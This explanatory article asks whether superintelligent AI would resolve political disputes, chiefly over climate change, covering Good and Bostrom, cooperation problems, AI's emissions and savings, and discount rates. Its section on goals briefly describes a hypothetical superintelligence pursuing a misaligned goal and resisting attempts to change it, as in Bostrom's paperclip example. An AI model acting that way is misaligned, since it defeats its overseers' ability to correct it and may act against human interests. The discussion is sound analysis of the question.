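# Would machines much smarter than humans be welcome, and would they change political disputes?

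## What is claimed for superintelligence, and what is objected

A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, including science, practical wisdom and social skill. Nobody has built one. Mathematicians and philosophers have speculated about such machines since at least the 1960s, and as of late 2026 some senior figures at AI companies say they are close. Many people who look forward to superintelligence expect it to deal with problems that governments have failed to solve, and their usual example is global warming. Some critics say the machine might act against human interests. Others say that global warming doesn't persist because of a lack of intelligence, so a smarter machine would not remove the main obstacles.

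### What the words mean

The strict definition above follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom excludes Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it was good at only one thing. He also excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no single person can, because nobody can hold a conversation with science as a whole and these groups are not unified enough to count as one intellect.

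Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, is a lower bar than superintelligence. People use both terms loosely. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of how people predict AI's future, say they have no very precise definition of AGI in mind. Goldman (2026), reporting for Fortune on policy proposals from the AI company OpenAI, explains superintelligence as AI that can outperform the smartest humans, but doesn't say at what or by how much.

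A "smarter" machine may think faster, about more subjects, or better. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, name faster processing as one possible route to superintelligence. A mind no cleverer than a good engineer, sped up a thousandfold, would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. A machine may also be able to think about more subjects, unlike Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Or it may think better and reach ideas that people would not reach in any amount of time, just as a roomful of chess beginners could not match a grandmaster however long they conferred. The difference matters for politics because a machine that is fast and brilliant at chemistry would be little help in negotiating a treaty unless it also had breadth.

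### The promise

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the best-known early version of the optimistic claim in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. An ultraintelligent machine, as he defines it, surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good also held that human survival depends on building one early. His proviso about control can get left out, as it does in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, a web page of his sayings that ends the sentence just before it.

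The argument also rests on the assumption that design takes only intellect. But even a brilliant designer has to wait for a factory to make a better chip, or for a trial to test a better drug.

Bostrom extended the claim from inventions to problems, and found it hard to think of any that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help to solve. He listed disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering of all kinds. But he was assuming a superintelligence equipped with advanced nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, so his examples depend heavily on that technology. He made a narrower claim about policy, that a superintelligence would understand better than people which policies lead to which results and which means best serve a given aim. He also thought it would outdo human thinkers on ethics, to the extent that ethical questions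 have correct answers that reasoning and evidence can reach.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the promise about climate explicit in his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*. In a passage quoted by the technology writer Siegler, Altman predicts that "fixing the climate", founding a space colony and discovering all of physics will eventually become commonplace. He expects this to happen gradually, with nearly limitless intelligence to generate ideas and abundant energy to carry them out. Siegler finds the over-promising forgivable but points out that the timelines are vague. That makes the prediction hard to test. The prediction also leaves out governments, voters and treaties.

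### The objection about goals

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, and a system that pursues something else is misaligned. In 1965, Good used the word "docile" for roughly the same idea.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the worry its standard form, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where a point can move along one of two orthogonal axes without moving along the other. Bostrom had already given an example in 2003 of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal.

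The thesis concerns what is possible. It does not establish how likely a bad goal is, or whether greater intelligence tends in practice to bring better values, which philosophers dispute. It implies that a machine clever enough to fix the climate would not necessarily fix it in a way that people could live with.

Bostrom's 2003 paper describes several ways a superintelligence could end up with a bad goal. A well-meaning team of programmers could make a big mistake in its goal system. In a subtler case, the machine could bring about a world that looks desirable at first but turns out to have permanently lost something essential. Its creators could also deliberately build it to serve only themselves. That last machine would be aligned, since it does what its makers intend, but everyone else might still have good reason to fear it.

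In his *Review of SuperIntelligence*, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, says that one of the flaws in Bostrom's 2014 book is its view that ethical behaviour is an especially difficult problem for AI research.

### The objection about politics

James Temple (2024), writing in MIT Technology Review a week after Altman's essay appeared, thought that nobody is in a position to make the essay's climate promise, even if the machine does exactly what people ask of it. In his view, the promise rests on a misunderstanding of the problem, because technical breakthroughs alone cannot solve global warming. He also objected to the essay's convenient implication that the electricity AI consumes today hardly matters because AI will later help to generate abundant clean power.

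Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), who take superintelligence very seriously, lend Temple some support. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, they assume for the sake of argument that it arrives this century. They picture many innovations, including in environmental sustainability, and economic growth plausibly several orders of magnitude faster than today's. Even so, they consider catastrophic coordination failures among the most important things to avoid. Developers who race to be first might skimp on safety. Later, a machine might discover a doomsday device that is cheap and easy to build, and containing it could require unprecedented agreements and surveillance. On this account, brilliant machines can increase the number of agreements the world has to reach.

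Bostrom gave the optimists' reply in 2003, arguing that if the benefits are vast enough, it matters less how people divide them, since even a tiny share would secure a very long and very good life. This is a serious answer to disputes about money, but a much weaker one to disputes about who is in charge, or about anything else that growth cannot multiply.

### Four parts of a political dispute

Whether Altman or Temple is closer to the truth depends on the kinds of question a dispute involves. Most political disputes mix four kinds, and intelligence bears on each differently.

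A factual question is one that evidence could settle, such as how many degrees the planet will warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The answer does not depend on anyone's politics, though people's willingness to believe it may. A technical question is one that an invention could settle. For example, most makers of new steel use coal to strip the oxygen from iron ore, which releases carbon dioxide, and the technical question is how to make steel as cheaply without those emissions. A superintelligence should do well on both kinds of question, though it would need measurements and trial plants as well as reasoning.

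In a cooperation problem, all would gain from acting together, but each gains by leaving the effort to others. In an invented world of 100 equal countries, a country that cuts its emissions pays 10. The cut brings benefits worth 50, spread evenly over all 100, so each country gets 0.5.

- If one country cuts alone, it pays 10 and gets back 0.5.
- If all 100 cut, each pays 10 and gets 50, a gain of 40.
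- If all the others cut, a country that drops out saves 10 and loses 0.5. It is better off by 9.5.

Even if everybody in this world knows all the facts and shares the same aim, the emissions continue because there is no way to hold each country to its part. A machine could draft an excellent treaty, but governments would have to sign it and then keep to it after the next election.

A value question is about what matters and how much, and people can differ on it while agreeing on the facts. Two economists with the same forecast of floods in 2150 and the cost of preventing them can disagree about how much people should give up now, because the forecast does not determine how to weigh the floods against the cost. Bostrom and colleagues take such differences as given. They observe that states, firms and individuals have different ideologies and different preferences over who should get the benefits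 and bear the responsibilities, and they do not argue for any one standard.

The optimists' case is strongest where the parts affect one another. Suppose an invention lowers the price of a cut in the 100-country world from 10 to 0.4. Each country now gains by cutting, whatever the others do, so the cooperation problem disappears without a treaty. The value question also matters less, because cutting emissions now requires giving up little. A purely technical advance could therefore resolve a dispute that looked political, but only if the price falls that far for every large source of emissions.

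### How close such machines are in late 2026

On 2 November 2026 Altman told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that AI had mostly not been as smart as the smartest scientists, and "now it's mostly smarter than them". According to The National, he said this change took place within the year. This is the estimate of someone who sells these systems. As an example, he said that 10,000 copies of an upcoming OpenAI model, working together for about four days, had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. That is roughly 110 years of working time for a single copy. The National noted that the claim could not immediately be independently verified. In the same conversation, Altman said that costs could fall in almost every way except that "atoms are still atoms", and named energy as his own main challenge.

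Firmer evidence came later that month. The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as formulated in Mathlib, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted it.

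On 25 November, Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines and one of about 76,000, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo announced the next day that he had finished checking the 76,000-line version, and the software had found no errors.

Human understanding lags well behind the proof. The 22 November version of Rubinstein's explanation for mathematicians ran to 265 pages and still had gaps. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in early December the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understands the proof, and that no journal had by then published a complete readable account. Mathematicians may catch up, as they did with a weaker relative of the hypothesis. In October, Quanta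 Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked an AI proof of it.

The proof surprised superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction, who had put the chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026 at 10%, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The same article says the result could mean that superintelligence is very near. It could also mean that skill at proofs does not carry far beyond mathematics and code, so a model can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematicians are still checking a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI. If it is correct, it would show that people could reach the result without AI.

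Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, expects rapid progress in every field. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes him as saying that know-how, "plumbing, and experimentation", rather than intelligence, now keep models from greatly surpassing humanity across all fields. This is also a concession that intelligence alone is not enough. Mathematics is unusually well suited to machines because a program can determine within a day whether a proof is correct, whereas no program can do the same for a policy such as a carbon tax.

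Some researchers deny that even AGI is near. Fisher and Severini, writing in January 2025, call these researchers skeptics and trace their disagreement with believers to three questions: whether intelligence is possible outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and what course technical progress takes in the long run. They argue that knowing how current models work settles none of these questions, which is why experts disagree about them too. AI's mathematical results in 2026 have made it harder to argue that progress has already levelled off, but they are much weaker evidence on whether a machine that proves theorems could run a ministry or bring two hostile governments to a deal.

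## Cutting emissions with AI-made technology

In the imaginary world of 100 countries, a cheap enough invention ended the cooperation problem without anyone changing their values. The nearest real case is the dispute over the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the layer. By the late 1990s rich countries had almost stopped making CFCs without giving up refrigerators.

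### Ozone, solar panels and batteries

Substitutes made it cheap to limit CFCs. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that doing so would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country acted. The United States therefore stood to gain whatever other countries did, like a country in the invented world once the price of a cut has fallen to 0.4.

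The order of events fits the optimists' view less well. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, gave up most of its search for substitutes around 1980, because new regulation looked unlikely and customers had no reason to pay more for a safer gas. It resumed the search in 1986, when regulation looked likely again. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits CFCs, in 1987, before substitutes were on sale for most uses. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join, and from the early 1990s a fund helped poorer countries pay for the switch. A machine that invented the substitutes in 1980 would have saved chemists some years of work. But unless the substitutes were as cheap as CFCs, it would still have taken a law to create a market for them.

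According to the investment bank Lazard, electricity from a new large solar farm in the United States cost $359 per megawatt-hour in 2009, about three times as much as from a new coal plant. By 2019 it cost $40, less than half as much as coal. Battery prices also fell. The research firm BloombergNEF found that lithium-ion packs cost over $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and about $115 in 2024, so the battery for a mid-sized electric car went from more than $60,000 to about $7,000.

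The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% each time the total number ever made has doubled, and no single invention caused the decline. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by 89%. Early on, somebody had to buy panels while they were still a bad deal, and governments, notably Germany's, paid people to do so. AI could speed up this progress. If better designs raised the fall per doubling from 20% to 25%, ten doublings would cut the price by 94%, and panels would cost about half as much as they otherwise would.

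Optimists point out that even an investor who doesn't care about the climate will now often choose solar. But cheap solar hasn't ended the wider dispute. In a reply to Altman, also published in German as t3n's *OpenAI*, Temple notes that the United States still made 60% of its electricity from fossil fuels in 2024, although it already had nuclear power, solar farms, wind turbines and batteries. CFCs also came from a few companies and had few uses, whereas carbon dioxide comes from power stations, steelworks, aircraft and household boilers, and each needs its own substitute at the right price.

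### What AI might save

The best-known estimate of how much AI could cut emissions covers uses that already exist, which are more modest than inventing a new refrigerant. It comes from *AI and climate change*, a chapter of the April 2025 report *Energy and AI* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that analyses energy markets. Software can find methane leaks in satellite images, choose driving routes that save 5 to 10% of fuel, and run heating and ventilation on about 10% less energy. The IEA estimates that carbon dioxide emissions would fall by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035 if industry, transport and buildings adopted such tools widely. That is around 5% of energy-related emissions, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025).

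The IEA calculated what would happen if people adopted the tools, but it does not predict that they will. It warns that nothing currently under way would ensure widespread adoption, so the effect in 2035 could be marginal. Companies lack data, skills and digital equipment. Rebound effects, in which people use more of something because it has become easier or cheaper, could also cancel the savings, for example if driverless cars draw passengers away from trains. However, the estimate leaves out any breakthroughs that AI might make in the next decade, which are what Altman is promising.

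In *Green and intelligent*, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) estimate a much larger cut of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year by 2035, from electricity, meat and dairy, and cars alone. They assume that a new product spreads along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. A product's position on the curve depends on how affordable, attractive and accessible it is. They score each product on these qualities for 2035 with and without AI's help, use the curve to find its market share in each case, and convert the difference into emissions. For electricity and cars, they add efficiency gains separately.

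Electricity accounts for 1.8 billion tonnes of the saving. This comes mainly from Stern and colleagues' assumption that better forecasting and grid management could raise the output of solar and wind farms by up to 20%. They think AI would do little to increase the number of farms built, because solar and wind are already so cheap and attractive. The 20% figure looks generous, since forecasting cannot increase the amount of sunlight or wind, and much of the gain would have to come from using power that now goes unused because grids don't accept it.

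Food is the largest part of the upper estimate, at up to 3 billion tonnes. In the most ambitious scenario, AI discovers proteins that taste better and cost no more than meat and dairy, and these alternatives take 27 to 50% of the market, compared with 8 to 14% without AI. As with CFCs, people could switch to a substitute without changing what they want. But meat grown from animal cells, one such substitute, has already started a new political dispute, and Italy and several American states have banned its sale, partly to protect farmers.

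Stern and colleagues leave out rebound effects and the use of AI in polluting activities, such as finding oil. Their data also isn't openly available, so the scores are hard to check. Even so, their lowest estimate of the savings is twice their highest estimate of the emissions from data centres, which run AI and most other online services. If their assumptions held, the three sectors would close a little over a third of the gap between their expected emissions path and an ambitious one.

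### Whether the savings repay the electricity

Data centres emitted about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year when the IEA wrote its 2025 report, or 0.5% of all emissions from burning fuel. In its 2026 update, summarised in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the agency expects their electricity use to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, and their emissions to reach around 350 million tonnes in 2035. IEA staff wrote in the Italian energy journal RiEnergia that emissions could reach 500 million tonnes by 2035 if AI spreads faster.

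To offset the extra emissions, AI has to save at least as much carbon dioxide as the growth in data centres adds. The table below assumes that data-centre emissions rise in a straight line from 180 million tonnes in 2025 and level off after 2035. It also attributes all the growth to AI, which overstates AI's share.

| Millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide | Expected growth | Rapid growth |
|---|---|---|
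| Data-centre emissions in 2035 | 350 | 500 |
| Increase over 2025, per year | 170 | 320 |
| Total extra emissions, 2025 to 2035 | 850 | 1,600 |
| Yearly savings needed by 2035 if they grow steadily from 2025 | 170 | 320 |
| Yearly savings needed by 2035 if they grow steadily from 2030 | 340 | 640 |
| Time to repay if 1,400 a year arrives all at once in 2035 | 8 months | 18 months |

AI needs to save less than many critics imply to offset its extra emissions. With expected growth and an early start, it needs to deliver only 12% of the IEA's 1,400 million tonnes of savings. *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes one small change that would contribute. Extending existing AI programs so that the use of renewable energy rises by 1% would save 120 million tonnes by 2035. But if savings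 stay below 170 million tonnes a year, AI will never offset its extra emissions.

The table leaves out a bigger drawback. If AI makes the economy grow faster, people will buy and make more things, and the IEA's 2026 update estimates that this could raise global energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035. The update also estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save about 3% of the energy that final users consume. These percentages don't measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that growth could cancel anywhere from a third of the savings to all of them. The agency adds that energy policy and technology affect demand far more than an AI boom does.

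If the savings arrive in full and nothing erodes them, subtracting 350 million tonnes from 1,400 million leaves a net cut of 1,050 million tonnes, or about 3% of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel in 2024. That cut would be worth having, but it would not fix the climate.

### The evidence behind the claims

Estimates of this kind draw on lists of examples, and the evidence for those examples is often weak. In *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), climate analyst Ketan Joshi collected 154 claims that some use of AI reduces emissions. They came from eight documents, including two chapters of the IEA's 2025 report, the paper by Stern and colleagues, and publications by Google and Microsoft. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic work, 29% cited company publications, and 36% cited nothing.

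Joshi traced some of the claims to embarrassingly weak sources. The IEA report says AI tools can avoid up to 50% of wasted building materials, but its source is the website of a company that sells construction estimates, and the website gives no primary evidence. Google claimed that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030. Joshi traced this to a 2021 blog post by the consultancy BCG, which had extrapolated from its experience with clients.

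A claim without a citation may still be true, and Joshi accepts that some of the examples rest on measured reductions. He didn't examine the models used to produce the billion-tonne totals, though he argues that weak examples cast doubt on the totals.

His more important finding is that 97% of the claims concern what he calls traditional AI, such as programs that forecast wind or recognise objects in satellite pictures. Only four, all from a 2023 Microsoft document, concern consumer generative AI, meaning general chatbots and tools that produce text, images and video. Yet he cites scenarios by the equipment maker Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. A society could therefore keep tools such as wind forecasts while building far fewer data centres.

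The 97% depends partly on his categories, because he counts a chatbot trained only on climate reports as traditional. Altman's promise is about future general models that invent things, and we can't learn much about models that can prove the Riemann hypothesis from a count of claims published between 2023 and 2025. Still, his distinction does show that today's wind forecasts are poor evidence for Altman's promise.

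### Building first and cleaning up later

Some technology leaders accept that AI will raise emissions for years and want to build it anyway. At a conference in Washington in October 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that the world was not going to meet its climate goals in any case, and that he would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than hold AI back and still have the problem. Joshi calls this "tactical fatalism". The argument is stronger than that label suggests, because holding back data centres would prevent only about 1% of emissions. But Schmidt leaves out the options between unlimited AI and no AI. Governments could, for example, let companies build data centres on condition that they also supply new clean power.

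Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar case to the New York Times journalist Ezra Klein in September 2026. According to Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026), he said there was "no question" that the world would use much more fossil fuel in four or five years, but that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Infobae's *CEO de Nvidia, Jensen Huang, cree que la IA hará que usemos* (2026) reports that he compared AI to surgery, in which doctors have to hurt patients to save them. He also argued that AI's electricity use will eventually increase demand for clean energy.

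The comparison with surgery leaves out two differences. A surgeon knows which operation to perform, whereas Huang told Klein that the answer could be solar, nuclear, hydropower or something else. A surgical patient also gets the cure in return for the pain, but people who die early from pollution linked to AI would gain nothing from a discovery in 2035. Infobae cites an estimate that this air pollution could cause up to 1,300 early deaths by 2028. In Jacobin, Noah Gordon likens Huang's argument to that of economists who discounted the future heavily and so preferred to leave climate costs to later, richer generations.

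In *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change* (2026), Alex Friedman, a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, answers this way of thinking with an imagined conversation. In 2035, people switch on a superintelligence that they spent $15 trillion on and ask it how to live longer and more prosperous lives. It tells them to stop emitting carbon. When they ask how, it replies that they have had the plan since the early 2020s, that the plan costs more than $6 trillion a year, and that it is reading their own research back to them. Cutting emissions has also become harder while they waited, because they burned more fossil fuel to power the machine, took on hidden debts to pay for it, and let the planet warm. Friedman concludes that climate change is a problem of willpower rather than information.

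The dialogue is funny and makes a fair point about the harm of waiting. By Friedman's figures, the money for the machine would have paid for about two and a half years of the plan. But he wrote the machine's lines and gave it nothing new to say. The joke would fail if the superintelligence answered with a recipe for zero-emission cement cheaper than today's. Friedman says that even nuclear fusion would come too late once warming has set off self-sustaining changes, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

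Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, also base their argument on timing. They say the world must cut greenhouse gas emissions by 18% before the end of the decade to keep even a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe. They see little reason to expect AGI in time, since nobody knows precisely how to build it and progress could stall for lack of hardware, data or some missing idea. Meanwhile, the race to build AGI is increasing fossil fuel use.

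Their figure for energy seems too high. They write that AI will need 3% of global energy by 2030, while the IEA expects all data centres to need around 3% of global electricity. Electricity is only about a fifth of global energy use, so their figure is roughly five times the IEA's. On the IEA's 2025 numbers, data centre growth up to 2030 adds less than 1% to emissions from burning fuel, which is small compared with a required cut of 18%.

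The argument about timing still holds after this correction, because a machine that arrives in 2035 cannot help anyone meet a 2030 target, even if it runs entirely on solar power. But it could still help later. Hattiangadi and colleagues cite a United Nations projection of up to 2.8 degrees of warming by 2100. On that path, an invention in 2040 could still prevent a lot of damage, though it could not bring back an ice sheet. The timing argument is therefore a strong reason not to delay other climate policies, but a weaker reason not to develop AI alongside them.

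The optimists' best reply to Friedman is that cheaper climate policies require less political will. Voters who reject a policy that costs each household $1,000 a year might accept one that costs $50, and a clean product that is cheaper than the dirty one needs no vote. Even Temple grants that cheaper and better alternatives make hard choices easier to accept politically. If governments have failed for decades to find the will, it is reasonable to work on reducing how much they need.

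AI companies might also help cut emissions as customers, whatever their machines invent. Slides from the IEA (2025) describe the technology sector as the largest corporate buyer of renewable power under long-term contracts, and as an early customer for batteries and new kinds of small nuclear reactor. Early customers made solar panels cheap. But the same companies are also buying gas turbines. In its 2026 update, the IEA expects gas plants at data centres, mostly in the United States, to supply between 15 and 27 gigawatts by 2030. The optimists' reply justifies the reactors and batteries, but not the gas plants.

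### Which delays intelligence could shorten

A superintelligence would probably save the most time in research. Stern and colleagues mention Google DeepMind's GNoME tool, which identified more than 2 million theoretical crystal structures, over 45 times as many as scientists had found before. Some of these might make better batteries or solar cells, although researchers still have to make and test each one. Better software can also get more out of existing equipment. In its 2025 report, the IEA estimated that existing AI tools could free up 175 gigawatts of capacity on power lines, so some places could avoid a long wait for a new line.

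Existing plants are a harder problem, because their owners have already paid for them. Suppose, with invented prices, that an old steelworks spends $400 on coal, ore and wages for each tonne of steel, while steel from a new works of the same kind would cost $500 a tonne, including construction. A machine discovers a clean process that costs $450 a tonne, also including construction.

- Nobody builds another coal-based works, since the clean process beats its full cost of $500.
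- The old works stays open, because it can still make steel for $400. If such plants last 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, only a quarter of them close in the first ten years.
- If the machine gets the clean process down to $350, owners save money by closing the old works at once.

A good invention therefore changes what people build next, but it has to be extraordinary to change what they do with the things they already have. Temple made the same objection in general terms. People have put trillions of dollars into power stations, factories, boilers and cars that burn fossil fuels, and few will write these off while they still work. A government could force plants to close early or pay their owners to close them, but either way it would have to win a political fight over who pays.

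Getting a permit is partly paperwork. Consultants now take months to produce an environmental assessment, which a capable machine could do in an afternoon if the field surveys already existed. It could also suggest a route for a power line that disturbs fewer people. But much of the waiting time exists so that people can object, and some will object to any route. Temple's examples are people who would lose money, a view or a place they value. A government can shorten the process without a superintelligence by giving these people less of a say.

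Construction is slow for more ordinary reasons, as AI companies are finding with their own data centres. According to the IEA's 2026 update, these data centres are waiting for grid connections, orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and a shortage of the memory that AI chips need will probably last until at least the end of 2027. Robots may eventually speed up construction, but they have to be built first.

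## Two climate disputes about values and power

Until clean substitutes are cheap everywhere, governments have to decide how much to pay to avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists use the social cost of carbon, which is the total harm, in today's money, that emitting one more tonne would do now and in later centuries. If the social cost is $190 a tonne, a rule is worth having only if it cuts emissions for less than that.

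### The price of a tonne of carbon

Much of the harm will come after the people who pay for the cuts have died. Its value today therefore depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage that economists take off a future cost or benefit to compare it with one today. Many of them use a formula that goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

- r is the discount rate.
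- δ (delta) is the discount for time alone. At 1.5% a year, the well-being of people living a century from now counts for 23% as much as that of people alive today, even if both groups are equally rich.
- g is the yearly growth in consumption per person.
- η (eta) measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich. If η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

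With growth of 2% a year, people a century from now will be about seven times as rich as people today. An extra dollar will then do 14% as much good as it does now if η is 1, but only 2% if η is 2.

Nicholas Stern, who later led the study of AI's possible savings in electricity, food and cars, reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government in 2006. Greaves explains in *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the debate, that Stern saw no moral reason to discount for time alone. He set δ at 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out for a reason unrelated to climate change. With η at 1 and growth of 1.3%, his discount rate came to 1.4%, and he called for large, immediate cuts in emissions.

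The American economist William Nordhaus objected in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006) that this advice depends decisively on a discount rate near zero. He favoured cuts that start small and grow. His figures of 1.5% for δ, 2 for η and 2% for growth give a discount rate of 5.5%. At Stern's rate, damage of $1 trillion in 100 years is worth $249 billion today. At Nordhaus's rate it is worth $4.7 billion, about a fiftieth as much.

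A smarter forecaster could improve the estimate of growth. The table shows how far that would bring the two men together.

| Values of δ and η | Growth | Discount rate | Value today of $1 trillion of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern's | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| Stern's | 2% | 2.1% | $125 billion |
| Nordhaus's | 1.3% | 4.1% | $18 billion |
| Nordhaus's | 2% | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |

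If Stern and Nordhaus both assumed 2% growth, Stern's figure would still be about 26 times Nordhaus's. Most of the remaining gap comes from η, and the rest from δ. Choosing them is a question of values, but not purely. Stern's δ of 0.1% is a forecast that humanity has roughly a one-in-ten chance of dying out within a century, and a machine might make a better one. But no forecast shows whether later lives should count for less, apart from the risk of extinction.

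The forecaster could also improve the estimate of the damage, which can end a practical argument without changing anyone's values. Suppose that preventing the damage costs $10 billion today. If the damage is $1 trillion, Stern would pay and Nordhaus wouldn't. If the damage is $3 trillion, preventing it is worth $14 billion today even at Nordhaus's rate, so both would pay. They disagree about this project only if the damage is between about $40 billion and $2.1 trillion. This range is wide, but a good forecast might well fall outside it.

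Nordhaus thinks economists should take the discount rate from the market, not set it on moral grounds. According to Greaves, he treats it as the return on capital and cites figures that cluster around 6%. If investments earn 5.5% a year, a government could invest $4.7 billion now and give people $1 trillion in a century, which would serve them better than a $10 billion project to prevent the damage. On this view, a machine with good enough financial data could settle the whole question.

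The argument is strong if somebody actually sets the money aside and nobody spends it for a hundred years. Otherwise the people who suffer the damage get nothing in return. Greaves adds that people's impatience about their own future is no guide to what a government owes people who aren't yet born. Using the market rate means taking a side in a dispute among economists. Some think a democratic government should act only for its present citizens, while others consider it a trustee for later generations too.

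Martin Weitzman, in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), was also sceptical of Stern's low rate, but he stressed how unsure economists are about the right one. If 1.4% and 5.5% are equally likely, the trillion dollars of damage is worth the average of $249 billion and $4.7 billion, or about $127 billion. A single rate of 2.1%, much closer to Stern's rate than to Nordhaus's, would give the same answer. This averaging makes sense for uncertainty about growth, but it is less convincing for a moral disagreement, because people who are sure of their values have no reason to accept the average.

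The formula also treats everyone alive at the same time as equally rich. Greaves points out that rich people today would pay for most of the cuts, while the poorest people, now and in the future, would gain most from them. A farmer in Bangladesh in 2100 may be no richer than a German taxpayer is now, in which case growth is no reason to discount the farmer's losses.

### If AI makes everyone richer

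Suppose someone shares all of Stern's values but expects AI to raise growth to 5% a year. The discount rate becomes 0.1% + 1 × 5% = 5.1%, and the trillion dollars of damage is valued at $6.9 billion today. People a century from now would be about 130 times as rich as people today, so they would hardly notice the loss. An optimist about AI can therefore accept Stern's ethics and still favor a policy close to Nordhaus's.

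This reasoning fails if the damage grows with the economy, as flood damage does when a city has more to lose. Suppose the world economy is $100 trillion, the population is constant, and warming will destroy 1% of output 100 years from now.

- With growth of 1.3%, output reaches $364 trillion. The loss is $3.6 trillion, which at 1.4% is worth $0.91 trillion today.
- With growth of 5%, output reaches $13,150 trillion. The loss is $131 trillion, which at 5.1% is also worth $0.91 trillion today.

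Growth makes no difference to the value of the loss if η is 1, but it would still reduce that value if η is 2, so the question about values arises again.

Faster growth can also cause more warming. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and economy. In its boldest scenario, AI works like a new industrial revolution, and income per person is growing by 4.1% a year by 2100. If governments do little to cut emissions, the world warms by 4.2 degrees. The social cost of carbon reaches $425 a tonne in 2050 and $4,107 in 2100, compared with $166 and $492 without AI.

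In a milder scenario, Ye and colleagues assume AI affects growth about as much as earlier computing did. The social cost then falls to $126 in 2050, because AI helps people adapt, for example through better flood warnings. Even in the bold scenario, the cost falls in the near term if governments adopt the best possible carbon tax. So the optimist may be right that a tonne emitted today matters less in a richer world, but only if governments cut emissions. The bold scenario's growth rates come from past industrial revolutions, and nobody can yet check whether AI will follow them.

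The growth may not come. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives more weight to damage in low-growth futures, because poorer people would find it harder to bear. A government that puts off emissions cuts because it expects 5% growth, and then gets 1%, leaves its successors with a hotter climate and less wealth than it planned.

### What the United States uses

EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) values the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $120, $190 or $340, using discount rates that start at 2.5%, 2% and 1.5% respectively. A rule that cuts emissions for $150 a tonne would pass a cost-benefit test at the two lower rates and fail at the highest.

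EPA averaged three models of the damage. Switching between them changes the 2020 value by less than a fifth, while lowering the discount rate by one percentage point nearly triples it. But the models may all be wrong in the same direction. EPA left out most of the damage from extreme weather and ocean acidification, among other things, and thought its values were probably too low.

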